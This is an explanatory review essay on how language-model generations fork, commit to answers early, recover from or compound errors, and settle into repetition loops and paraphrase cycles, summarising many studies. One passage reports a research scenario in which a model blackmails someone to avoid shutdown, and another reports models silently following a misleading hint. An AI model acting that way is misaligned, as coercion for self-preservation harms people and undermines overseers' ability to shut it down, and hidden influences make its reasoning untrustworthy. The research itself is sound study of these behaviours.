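All of this assumes that the model samples each token from the same distribution it uses for the continuations. Tokens inserted by a user, a tool or an attacker can shift the probability by any amount, any number of times. The bound also doesn't apply when the base path is decoded greedily. If the most probable token slightly favours the same answer at every step, the shifts along that path add up instead of cancelling out.

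### Forking tokens in ordinary answers

Bigelow and colleagues applied their method to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. For each answer, they tracked how far the outcome distribution moved from its starting point and tested whether this distance followed a single trend or broke abruptly. They counted an answer as having a change point if at least one break was more than nine times as probable as no break.

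| Task | Answers with a change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Multiple-choice maths (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School-level maths (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

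Survival is the estimated probability of completing the base path without sampling a token that leads to a very different outcome distribution. With two possible answers, "very different" means a shift of more than about 42 percentage points. Survival can be low even when a path has no change points. In the coin task, the base paths had none, but their average survival was 0.20, so sampling would usually have picked at least one such token. This is because there were many opportunities to sample one, even though each was improbable.

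Some forks were easy to understand. One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the 34th token, where the model named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. From then on, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong actress. In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out at 8.9 but then continued with "9", which had a probability of 54%, ahead of "8" with 29%, and ended up with 9.8. This fork came near the end, where change points were common in three of the seven tasks. Most change points came early in the name task and in the middle in HotpotQA and the two maths tasks.

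Other forks were at punctuation marks. In a maths problem about electricity use, an opening bracket after "weekly consumption" made $3,528 the most likely answer, whereas the word "by" made it $504. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes similar cases that suggest how a punctuation mark can change the answer. In one, a small model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. When the researchers weakened an internal signal that favours common words, the model wrote "invited" instead and counted the host. The comma and the verb began different clauses, and only the verb's clause could include the host. But the signal stayed weakened for the rest of the answer, so the comma may not have been the only cause.

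Estimates from 30 continuations are noisy. If the true probability is 0.5, their standard error is about 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of about 13. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the analysis with 200 continuations per candidate token, and 1,000 in a few cases, using two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 exam questions. Most of the small jumps disappeared, and the error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, as expected if it came only from sampling. The outcome distribution was now flat or drifted slowly, apart from occasional sharp breaks. Breaks larger than 0.15 remained in 35 questions and breaks larger than 0.20 in 21, so forking tokens are real, but many answers have no large ones.

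### Decisive steps in long reasoning

Reasoning models write long texts, so researchers usually resample them by sentence or paragraph instead of by token. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) studied 20 solutions to difficult maths problems by a 14-billion-parameter model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence the model wrote 100 continuations, and the researchers compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence of different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work changed the answer more than sentences that did calculations.

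An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, gives a different ranking, with calculations mattering most. The rankings differ because a plan often determines the calculation that follows. When resampling deletes the calculation and lets the model continue, the model will probably do the same calculation again, so resampling shows where the outcome is decided. A model forced to answer before the calculation doesn't have the result yet, so the older method shows when the model can first state the outcome.

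Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For a success rate p in that range, p(1 − p) lies between 0.19 and its maximum of 0.25, so a single sentence has more room to change the outcome than it would on problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested three Qwen3 models on 180 maths problems covering a wider range of difficulty. They sampled 50 continuations after every step and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of reaching the response's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Few steps were consequential. In one response, the step "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no effect, while a similar-sounding doubt about one point's coordinates led to the discovery of a sign error and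 raised the probability of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Almost every response on the hardest problem sets had at least one consequential step, and fewer did on easier sets.

This rarity follows partly from the martingale bound. On average, at most 25 steps per response can shift the chance of a correct answer by at least 0.1. That could be half the steps in a 50-step response, but only 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step response. The limit can be up to four times as high for the main measure Du, Hoyle and colleagues used, because the answer it tracks is known only after the response is finished, but this limit doesn't grow with length either. They found a smaller share of consequential steps when the model reasoned at length, as we would expect from the bound even if the reasoning were no less useful.

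Many responses were also likely to be correct from the start. When the smallest model used its long reasoning mode, the share of responses whose chance of being correct was above one half at every step rose from 24% to 61%. Du, Hoyle and colleagues conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But a probability of 0.6 also counts as above one half, and an outcome with that probability is almost as uncertain as a coin toss. The researchers also excluded the longest 19% of the reasoning responses, whose outcomes may well have stayed uncertain the longest.

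Many small shifts in the same direction can change the final answer without any single sentence being decisive. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They selected responses that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied the opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The martingale rule does not apply here, because the copied sentences came from a model that had seen the hint. Fifty shifts of 0.01 in the same direction would move the probability by 0.5, although their squares add up to only 0.005.

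Macar and colleagues also studied a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail. When the researchers removed such a sentence and resampled, its content usually stopped reappearing after one to four attempts. Sentences that planned the blackmail took more attempts to eliminate, and eliminating their content had a larger effect. An experiment that deletes a sentence only once can therefore underestimate its importance, because the model may express the same idea again a few lines later.

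They then inserted sentences that expressed doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or copied from other responses hardly changed the rate of blackmail, although the martingale bound does not limit their effect. The model often ignored them or soon overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

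### When the answer settles

The strongest evidence for early commitment comes from *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* by Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026). They forced three reasoning models to answer after every sentence and recorded each model's confidence. For one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. After the largest rise, which they call the commitment boundary, the answer hardly changed. On average, Google's Gemma 4 reached this boundary after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%.

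These figures exclude problems that the model could solve without reasoning and responses where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5, so confidence had to rise by a large amount somewhere in each remaining response. Because Scalena and colleagues used forced answers, the boundary may mark the sentence that completes a calculation, even if an earlier plan had already determined the result.

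They also altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when the alterations came after it. But in the first condition, the model saw only the altered text up to the boundary and had to answer immediately, while in the second it could still read the whole intact solution before the altered part. The experiment shows that the later text was mostly unnecessary for the answer, but it doesn't show that an early error would persist if the model could continue reasoning.

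Other studies found that models commit to an answer later. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that steps stopped influencing the answer about 85% of the way through short maths solutions, and between 70 and 100% of the way through a set of logic problems. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a stricter test, which counts an answer as settled only once it is correct and stays correct at every later point. Halfway through the reasoning, at most 18.8% of responses passed this test for any combination of model and problem size, though this figure includes responses that ended with a wrong answer and so could never pass. The contrast with Gemma 4 is still large. The type of task probably explains part of it, since a model may not have the last digits of a long calculation until it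 has worked them out.

After a reasoning model first proposes an answer, much of the text that follows is checking that doesn't change it. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models propose an answer about eight times per response, but in around 87% of cases they propose the same answer every time. Unneeded steps also appear earlier in the response. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimated that about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large Chinese model, had almost no causal effect on the answer, and in the responses it examined, these steps alternated with influential ones.

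### Is early instability easier to recover from?

*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's answers were more often correct when the largest disturbance came early in the response. This looks like the opposite of what one might expect if answers settle early, since early disturbances would then do the most damage. The researchers measured disturbance at each token by adding the model's uncertainty about the next token to the change in its predictions since the previous step. In 100 answers to school-level maths problems by a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 46% when this sum peaked in the first quarter of the response, 35% when it peaked in the second quarter and 14% when it peaked in the second half.

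The last figure comes from 14 responses, two of them correct, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 43%. A late peak also leaves little time to recover, particularly since Chen and colleagues stopped responses after 128 tokens. To address this, they repeated the comparison using only the peak within the first 50 tokens. Accuracy was 54% for peaks in the first quarter of that window, 47% in the second quarter and 28% in the second half. A peak anywhere in that window leaves time to recover, so a lack of time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

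The result is a correlation, since Chen and colleagues did not perturb anything, and they call the position of the peak descriptive rather than causal. A hard problem could cause both a late peak and a wrong answer, because the model would get through the opening easily and become uncertain only at the difficult step. Their signal also measures uncertainty about the next word, not about the final answer. The change in predictions alone was barely better than chance at identifying wrong answers, so most of the signal's predictive power came from uncertainty, which can be high even when the model is only choosing between synonyms.

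The finding is therefore compatible with early commitment. An early peak may mark the point where generation settles on one of two approaches, and if that approach is a good one, the rest of the answer has few further peaks. An experiment could test whether timing itself matters by forcing equally unlikely tokens early in some runs and late in others, on the same problems and with enough tokens left to finish, and comparing the distributions of outcomes.

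### Fewer plausible continuations

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how many ways a text can plausibly continue. It defines the branching factor as exp(H), where H is the average entropy (uncertainty) per token. The branching factor is 4 if four next tokens are always equally likely, and about 1.4 if one token always has a probability of 90% and another 10%.

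In most of the experiments, the branching factor fell as the text went on. Alignment training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, lowered it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. Assistants therefore have fewer plausible tokens to sample at each step, which helps explain why changes in sampling settings affect them less. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model without alignment training lost 31% of its usual accuracy under the least favourable settings, while its assistant version lost 20%.

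The final answer can still be uncertain when the branching factor is low. At a branching factor of 1.2 per token, 100 tokens have the equivalent of about 80 million equally likely continuations. For the answer to be as uncertain as a coin toss, the remaining text needs a total entropy of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Each token contributes ln 1.2, or about 0.18, so four tokens are enough. A branching factor of 1.2 therefore rules out that much uncertainty only when fewer than four tokens remain. Before that, the continuations may lead to different answers or all to the same one.

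In another experiment, Yang, Li and Holtzman cut a reasoning model's answers at the 25th or the 200th token and let it continue afresh. Accuracy dropped substantially, and more sharply at the 200th token, which they take as evidence that models commit to a path. But if the model samples the new continuation in the same way as the original, the martingale property implies that average accuracy stays the same wherever the cut is made. The drop must therefore come from some other difference, such as the choice of answers to restart, the sampling settings or the length limit, so it is not evidence of commitment.

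The branching factor, which measures the range of plausible continuations, fell as the text grew, but unexpected input raised it again. In the researchers' clearest causal test, they replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at the replacement, then fell as the model read more of its own output, both in raw models and in trained assistants. In a simulated task, it also rose when the model learned that part of a plan had failed, though less in the more heavily trained models.

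## Whether early mistakes accumulate or are corrected

According to one well-known argument, a language model that writes a long text is almost certain to make a mistake that spoils it. If each token is wrong with probability e, a text of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)^n.

This is the same formula as the one for how long two runs stay identical, with mistakes in place of flipped tokens. With e = 0.01, the chance of making no mistakes is 37% over 100 tokens and 0.004% over 1,000. The argument is best known from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, whose slides for a 2023 debate included one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means generating text one token at a time, as described here).

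### The premises of the compounding argument

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to reach the more hopeful conclusion that small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks feasible. A model that gets each step right with probability p can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of having made no mistakes falls to s. For s = 0.5, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about ten times as many at 99.9%.

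Both readings assume that errors occur independently and at a constant rate, that the model never recovers from an error, and that every token or step is essential.

For the same average error rate, more texts are flawless if the errors cluster in some of them. Suppose half of all texts are easy and contain no errors, while the other half have an error rate of 2% per token. The average rate is 1%, and 57% of 100-token texts are flawless, compared with 37% if every text had a 1% rate. Errors can also cluster because one mistake makes the next more likely. This adds errors to texts that already have one, but it doesn't change the share of flawless texts, which depends only on the chance of a first mistake.

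Most tasks clearly don't depend on every token. In the rounding experiments, programs with different wording nearly always passed or failed the same tests. If only 10 of the 100 tokens could spoil the result, the chance of success would be 90%.

Recovery has a similar effect. If the model repairs 90% of its mistakes in time, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a 100-token text again succeeds 90% of the time. But at 10,000 tokens, the chance of success is again only 0.005%, because one mistake in ten is never repaired. In the two-state chain described at the start, the probability of being off course levels off because every deviation eventually ends. Whether a long text is almost certain to fail therefore depends on whether some mistakes permanently affect the result.

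### Exposure bias

Well before current models, researchers worried that errors would accumulate during generation, a concern known as exposure bias. A language model is trained to predict the next word in text that people wrote, but when it generates text, it predicts each word from its own earlier output. One odd word could create an unfamiliar context, leading to more mistakes that make the context even less familiar.

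He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested whether early mistakes accumulate in a small model trained on Wikipedia. They had it continue real article text, text it had written itself, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. Even after random words, the model returned to grammatical English, but the text did not make sense. In one continuation, a politician "had died that same day of mild cancer of the left foot".

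He and colleagues had a model continue openings taken from real text, from its own text, or from shuffled text, and scored the 20-word continuations by their similarity to real articles. Continuations of real text scored at most about 1% better than continuations of the model's own text, and the gap did not widen as the opening grew from 20 to 60 words. Continuations of real text scored 6 to 10% better than continuations of shuffled text, but this gap shrank as the model wrote more text of its own after the shuffled passage, an effect they call self-recovery.

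Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion. They let GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, continue Wikipedia passages for up to 512 tokens. At every token, they measured how far its predictions differed from those of a reference model, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia. If ε is the average error per token when the model reads human text, the total error over T tokens must lie between

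Tε and T²ε.

The lower limit applies if mistakes have no effect on later ones, and the upper limit if each mistake spoils everything after it.

The total grew faster than linearly with length. Arora and colleagues call the growth nearly quadratic, which describes the shape of the curve, because the total stayed far below the upper limit. For 512 tokens, the upper limit is 512 times the lower limit, but the total was 61% above the lower limit under greedy decoding and 39% above it with ordinary sampling.

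The two results are compatible partly because He and colleagues studied shorter texts. If the excess under ordinary sampling grew in proportion to length and reached 39% at 512 tokens, the error rate at the 60th token would be only about 9% higher than at the start. He and colleagues also compared predictions of single words and found that errors were 1 to 3% larger after the model's own text than after real text. This increase is smaller than 9%, but the two studies used different models and measures.

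The studies also define success differently. A model that returns to fluent English after a shuffled passage has recovered its style but may have changed the subject. He et al. acknowledge that a model ignoring its context entirely would show no exposure bias. Arora et al. count any disagreement with the reference model's predictions, given everything written so far, as an error, so a fluent continuation can still score poorly.

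The decoding method also affects how much error accumulates. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 kept repeating one sentence about a naval blockade. Raising the temperature to 1.2 reduced the repetition and the excess error, which fell to 25%. More randomness presumably makes unlikely words more common, but it also gives the model more chances to leave a bad continuation.

### A wrong step in a chain of reasoning

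Reasoning models can reread and revise their work before they answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this ability in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by inserting mistakes into the reasoning of nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition maths problems that every model had already solved. They cut each solution at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and had another model add one wrong step. The original model then continued from there eight times. For comparison, they also inserted steps from the same outside model that were meant to be correct.

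The table shows how often six of the models still reached the right answer, in per cent.

| Model | Wrong step at 10% | Correct step at 10% | Wrong step at 90% | Correct step at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 81.6 | 85.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 96.8 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.7 | 93.3 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
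| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 97.5 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 98.9 |

Larger models recovered more often, and most models did worse when the wrong step came early. The comparison with correct steps suggests that the error itself is not the main reason they did worse early. The smallest model's success rate was 11.7 points higher after a late cut than after an early one with a wrong step, and 11.1 points higher with a correct step. An early cut removes most of a solution that was known to succeed, so the model has to redo more of the work and has more chances to fail. The wrong step lowered the smallest model's success rate by about three points at either position, and that of most other models by less than one.

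Some of the inserted steps may not have been wrong. In the paper's example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. The supposedly wrong step restates this as 500 + n = 9n − 12, where n is the two-digit number, which is correct and leads to the answer, 64. However, the results were similar when von Recum and colleagues inserted invented mathematical facts instead. The smallest model then succeeded 82.9% of the time after an early insertion and 93.7% after a late one.

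They also inserted up to five wrong steps in a row into solutions to logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 94.2% after one wrong step to 84.9% after five. If each wrong step had independently spoiled 5.8% of the answers, accuracy would have fallen to 74%. The drop was probably smaller because the same difficult problems failed each time. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 45.6%, while the two strongest models stayed above 99%.

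### When the whole line of reasoning is wrong

Models recover much less often from a long wrong passage. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, put passages of unhelpful reasoning at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Some passages solved the right problem incorrectly, some solved a slightly altered problem, and some dealt with an unrelated question. Accuracy fell for models of every size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and in the worst case by 92% of its original value.

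The results differ greatly from those of the previous experiment, although both studies tested models from the R1-Distill family. A single wrong step follows reasoning that the model wrote itself and that led to a correct answer, so the context still contains much that contradicts the error. When the model is given a complete wrong solution, the only evidence against it is the original question. The solution also often ends by stating a final answer, which gives the model little reason to continue reasoning. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) used a similar design and also found that accuracy fell substantially. Its first step contained all the reasoning needed for a solution, but with a slightly altered final number.

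Von Recum and colleagues found that EXAONE-Deep, a 32-billion-parameter model, recovered from an early wrong step 99.3% of the time. When they instead inserted the opening of an unrelated train of thought at the same point, the model reached the right answer only 48.7% of the time. When they inserted it late, after the model had done more of its own work on the problem, the figure was 80.4%.

Larger models were not always better at recovering. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of an unrelated passage, their smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The larger models were more likely to continue the inserted passage. That tendency is useful when the context is sound, since language models are trained to continue text well.

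### When errors in the context lead to more errors

A model may also make new mistakes because its context already contains some. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and studied it with a task that requires almost no planning. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to a set of common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result, without writing out any reasoning.

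Most models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best one, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If accuracy were the same on every turn, that would correspond to about 95.5% per turn. But accuracy fell as the conversation went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model correctly updated the previous total, whether or not that total was right.

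This decline could be due to the length of the context or to the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased.

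Increasing model size solved only the first of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models imitate their previous answers as they would imitate examples from a user. Each mistake would then make further mistakes more likely, just as drawing a colour from Pólya's urn makes that colour more likely to be drawn again.

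Self-conditioning does not necessarily mean that errors grow without limit. Suppose each mistake causes m further mistakes on average, and each of those causes m more. If m is below 1, one original mistake leads to a total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

mistakes, which is two for m = 0.5 and ten for m = 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until almost every step is wrong. The experiment shows that m is above zero for models that answer directly, but not whether it reaches 1. Self-conditioning also cannot explain why flawless runs became rare, since the first mistake in a run has no earlier mistake to build on.

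Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. When the models reasoned before each answer, they were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they seem to have avoided the influence of the mistakes without having to notice them. Hiding older turns also helped models that did not reason, as it did for the tiny perturbations in the attention-window experiment. But this works only if the model no longer needs the hidden text, and it does not correct a total that is already wrong.

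Asking models to check their previous total at every turn helped one family of models at first, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

When models could reason and received all the words at once, they could add far more numbers. GPT-5, released in 2025, added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432. Under the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. The final answer alone doesn't show whether the model made that few errors or made more and corrected most of them.

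### Early assumptions in conversations

Users often reveal what they want bit by bit, and a model that answers too early has to guess the rest. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, which suggests an answer of three hours. Then the user adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Jay therefore gains 12 an hour and needs five hours, so a model that has already answered must revise its solution.

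Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower in these conversations than with the complete instruction. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording was not the main cause. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. They wrote longer replies, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

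Most of the decline came from inconsistency between runs. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's good runs, at the 90th percentile of its scores, with its bad runs, at the 10th. Good runs scored 16% lower in conversation than with the complete instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Greedy decoding reduced GPT-4o's gap from about 18 points to 3 with complete instructions, but in conversation a gap of around 30 points remained even when the simulated user was also decoded greedily. Small differences in an early reply presumably changed what the model built on in later ones.

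The clearest evidence that early replies have a lasting effect comes from a test in which the user repeated every piece of information in a final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6% with this repetition and 59.1% without it. It scored 90.9% when it received the same pieces in one message with no earlier conversation. The model had all the information in that message and in the repeated version, so the 14-point difference between them must come from the earlier conversation. Part of the difference may be due to the longer context, since the researchers did not replace the model's early answers with neutral text of the same length.

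Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised GPT-4o's score only to 65.3%. This is the more realistic remedy, because a real user doesn't know in advance which turn will be the last, but it leaves the model's mistaken attempts in the context.

Later work suggests that models answer too early partly because of how they are trained. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) found that most models rarely held back an answer when information was missing, and that rewarding them for waiting improved their results. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training taught an 8-billion-parameter model to defer its answer in the early turns and then answer as it would have with the complete instruction. This raised its accuracy in such conversations from 44.7% to 71.7%. The test had only about 100 instructions per task, but the gain is well outside the margin of error.

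Newer models can still fail when a user changes an instruction. *FailureScope* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 363 deliberately difficult conversations and grouped the tasks by which models failed them. In one group of ten tasks, which involved revised instructions and references to much earlier text, the GPT and Claude models failed about 90% of the time, while DeepSeek-v3.2 solved all ten. Because the groups were based on failures, the 90% rate does not show how common such failures are. The study also did not repeat the comparison with complete instructions, so it cannot show whether the 39% decline has shrunk.

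### What makes correction more likely

To correct a mistake, a model needs something in the context that contradicts it. In the maths and logic problems, the model can find a contradiction by comparing a wrong step with the question and with its own earlier work. When a model guesses what a user wants, often nothing in the context contradicts the guess yet, and the model can check it only by asking.

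Language models often fail to correct errors that they can recognise. When Yang and colleagues asked large models whether a passage addressed the question, the models identified unrelated passages almost perfectly. Yet the same models often continued those passages when they appeared in their own reasoning. The researchers read 30 failed attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered some detail within the wrong line of reasoning, but not the line of reasoning itself.

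Such expressions of doubt seem to help. In unaltered reasoning, von Recum and colleagues classified about 15% of sentences as expressing doubt. The share rose sharply after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. When they had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, the share fell to about 7%, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. But paraphrasing sometimes altered the content too. GPT-5.1 judged 7% of the maths paraphrases not equivalent to the original.

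Adding the word "Wait" after an insertion tests the effect of doubt more directly. On logic problems, it raised the rate of recovery from a wrong step by less than one percentage point, but there was little room for improvement. After an early switch to an unrelated topic, it raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points. Yang and colleagues added a similar phrase after complete but incorrect solutions. This raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but only to about half its normal level.

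The ability of the model that continues the text matters more than which model began it. When von Recum and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue reasoning that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had begun and that contained inserted text, it reached the right answer in 97.1% of cases. When the small model continued QwQ-32B's reasoning instead, it succeeded in 67.1% of cases, only slightly more than the 65.3% it achieved when continuing its own.

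Models also need extra tokens to correct mistakes. After a wrong step, reasoning was on average 10% longer than the original for the 14-billion-parameter model and 32% longer for the smallest model. A paragraph of unrelated Wikipedia text made the smallest model's reasoning more than seven times as long. A strict token limit may therefore prevent a model from correcting a mistake that it could otherwise have fixed.

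## Attractors, and how hard a settled generation is to move

Some contexts help a model correct its errors, but others fill up with text that supports whatever the model is already doing, so quite different beginnings lead to the same kind of ending. Such an ending counts as an attractor only if many starting points lead to it and small perturbations do not move the generation away from it. Most studies test only one of these conditions.

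### Repetition loops

The simplest attractor is a loop, in which the model repeats one passage until it reaches the length limit. Farid ran two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, on 40 prompts, generating 320 tokens per prompt with greedy decoding. Each model ended in a loop on 37 of the 40 prompts, and the repeated passage was typically 22 or 23 tokens long.

With random sampling, a model leaves the loop when it happens to pick a different token. Suppose that at every step the token that continues the loop leads a single competitor by a logit gap G. At temperature T, the competitor's probability is

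1/(1 + exp(G/T)) ≈ exp(−G/T).

In N tokens there are N chances to pick the competitor, so the expected number of exits is about N · exp(−G/T). It reaches one when

T = G/ln N.

For G = 8 and N = 1,000, this temperature is 8/6.91, or 1.16, which gives the model a 63% chance of leaving the loop within 1,000 tokens. At half that temperature, the chance is only 0.1%. With ten times as many tokens, the temperature needed for a 63% chance falls only to 0.87.

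In real loops the gap varies from token to token, and the model nearly always leaves the loop where the gap is smallest. At T = 0.5, for example, it is about 3,000 times as likely to leave at a token with a gap of 4 as at one with a gap of 8. Farid therefore takes the smallest gap in each cycle and counts cycles instead of tokens.

The gap also widens as the loop repeats. In GPT-2, its median was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With one competing token and T = 0.5, the chance of leaving during a cycle would fall from 33% to 0.9% to 0.07%. Each repetition adds another copy of the passage to the context, which makes the next repetition more likely, as in Pólya's urn.

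Because of this deepening, the formula with a constant gap poorly predicts when real loops end. In Pythia-160M, the smallest gap levelled off at a median of 3.6. With one competitor and that gap from the start, the model would need a temperature of about 1.15 to have an even chance of leaving the loop within 16 cycles. Farid calculated the actual temperature from the model's logits and got a median of 0.48. The model often leaves in the early cycles, while the gap is still small, and many tokens besides the closest competitor can also end the loop.

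If the gap grew by a fixed amount per cycle, the chance of leaving the loop on each cycle would shrink so fast that the sum of these chances over infinitely many cycles would be finite, and the model might never leave. In most of the loops Farid measured, the gap levelled off instead, so a model that keeps sampling at a fixed temperature must eventually leave. Under sampling, these loops are therefore metastable states rather than attractors in the strict sense, although a deep one can outlast any text of realistic length.

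A common sampling rule, top-p, can nevertheless make a loop permanent. It keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to at least p. Once the repeated token alone has probability p, it is the only one left. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call a loop locked when the sampler continues it with probability one, which never happens under plain temperature sampling. With p = 0.9 and a single competitor, the repeated token reaches probability 0.9 if the temperature T is at most G/ln 9, where G is the gap between the two tokens' logits. GPT-2's loops settled at a median gap of 4.2, which would lock the loop at any temperature up to 1.9. Further competitors lower this limit.

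Raising the temperature frees a model from loops but soon makes the text incoherent. GPT-2 did best at a temperature of 0.8, where 82% of its texts were neither repetitive nor incoherent by Farid's measures. The share was below 25% at 0.6 and at 0.9. Farid also tried raising the temperature only when a loop began. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts that ended in a loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. Deleting the loop and sampling again from its first token did little better, because the earlier text that led to the loop was still in the context.

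The small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B reached an answer within 1,024 tokens on 11 of 18 school-level maths problems at T = 0.6, but on only five at T = 0.2. None of its texts at T = 0.2 contained an exact loop. Instead, the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words until it ran out of tokens. With 18 problems, the difference between the two temperatures could be chance, but the repetition shows that a generation's meaning can be stuck while its wording still changes.

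### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they asked eight models to paraphrase a text for 15 rounds, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. Most texts began to alternate between two versions instead of moving further and further from the original. In a sentence about the American filibuster, GPT-4o mini wrote "safeguard" and "dominating" in round 7, switched to "protection" and "overpowering" in round 8, and returned to the first pair in round 9.

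To measure the pattern, the researchers compared each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier and subtracted the average edit distance from one. A score of 1 means perfect alternation. GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 on English sentences and Llama-3-70B scored 0.60. Instructing GPT-4o mini to vary its grammar more lowered its score on longer texts from 0.80 to 0.67. Versions two rounds apart still differed by only 0.33, about half the distance between a text and its direct paraphrase.

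The task helps explain why the cycle has two steps. A paraphrase must differ from the text the model is given, and the most probable wording that differs is often the version before it. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model that earlier version and required the paraphrase to differ from both, the outputs settled into a three-step cycle. Other reversible tasks, such as translating a paragraph back and forth, also produced two-step cycles.

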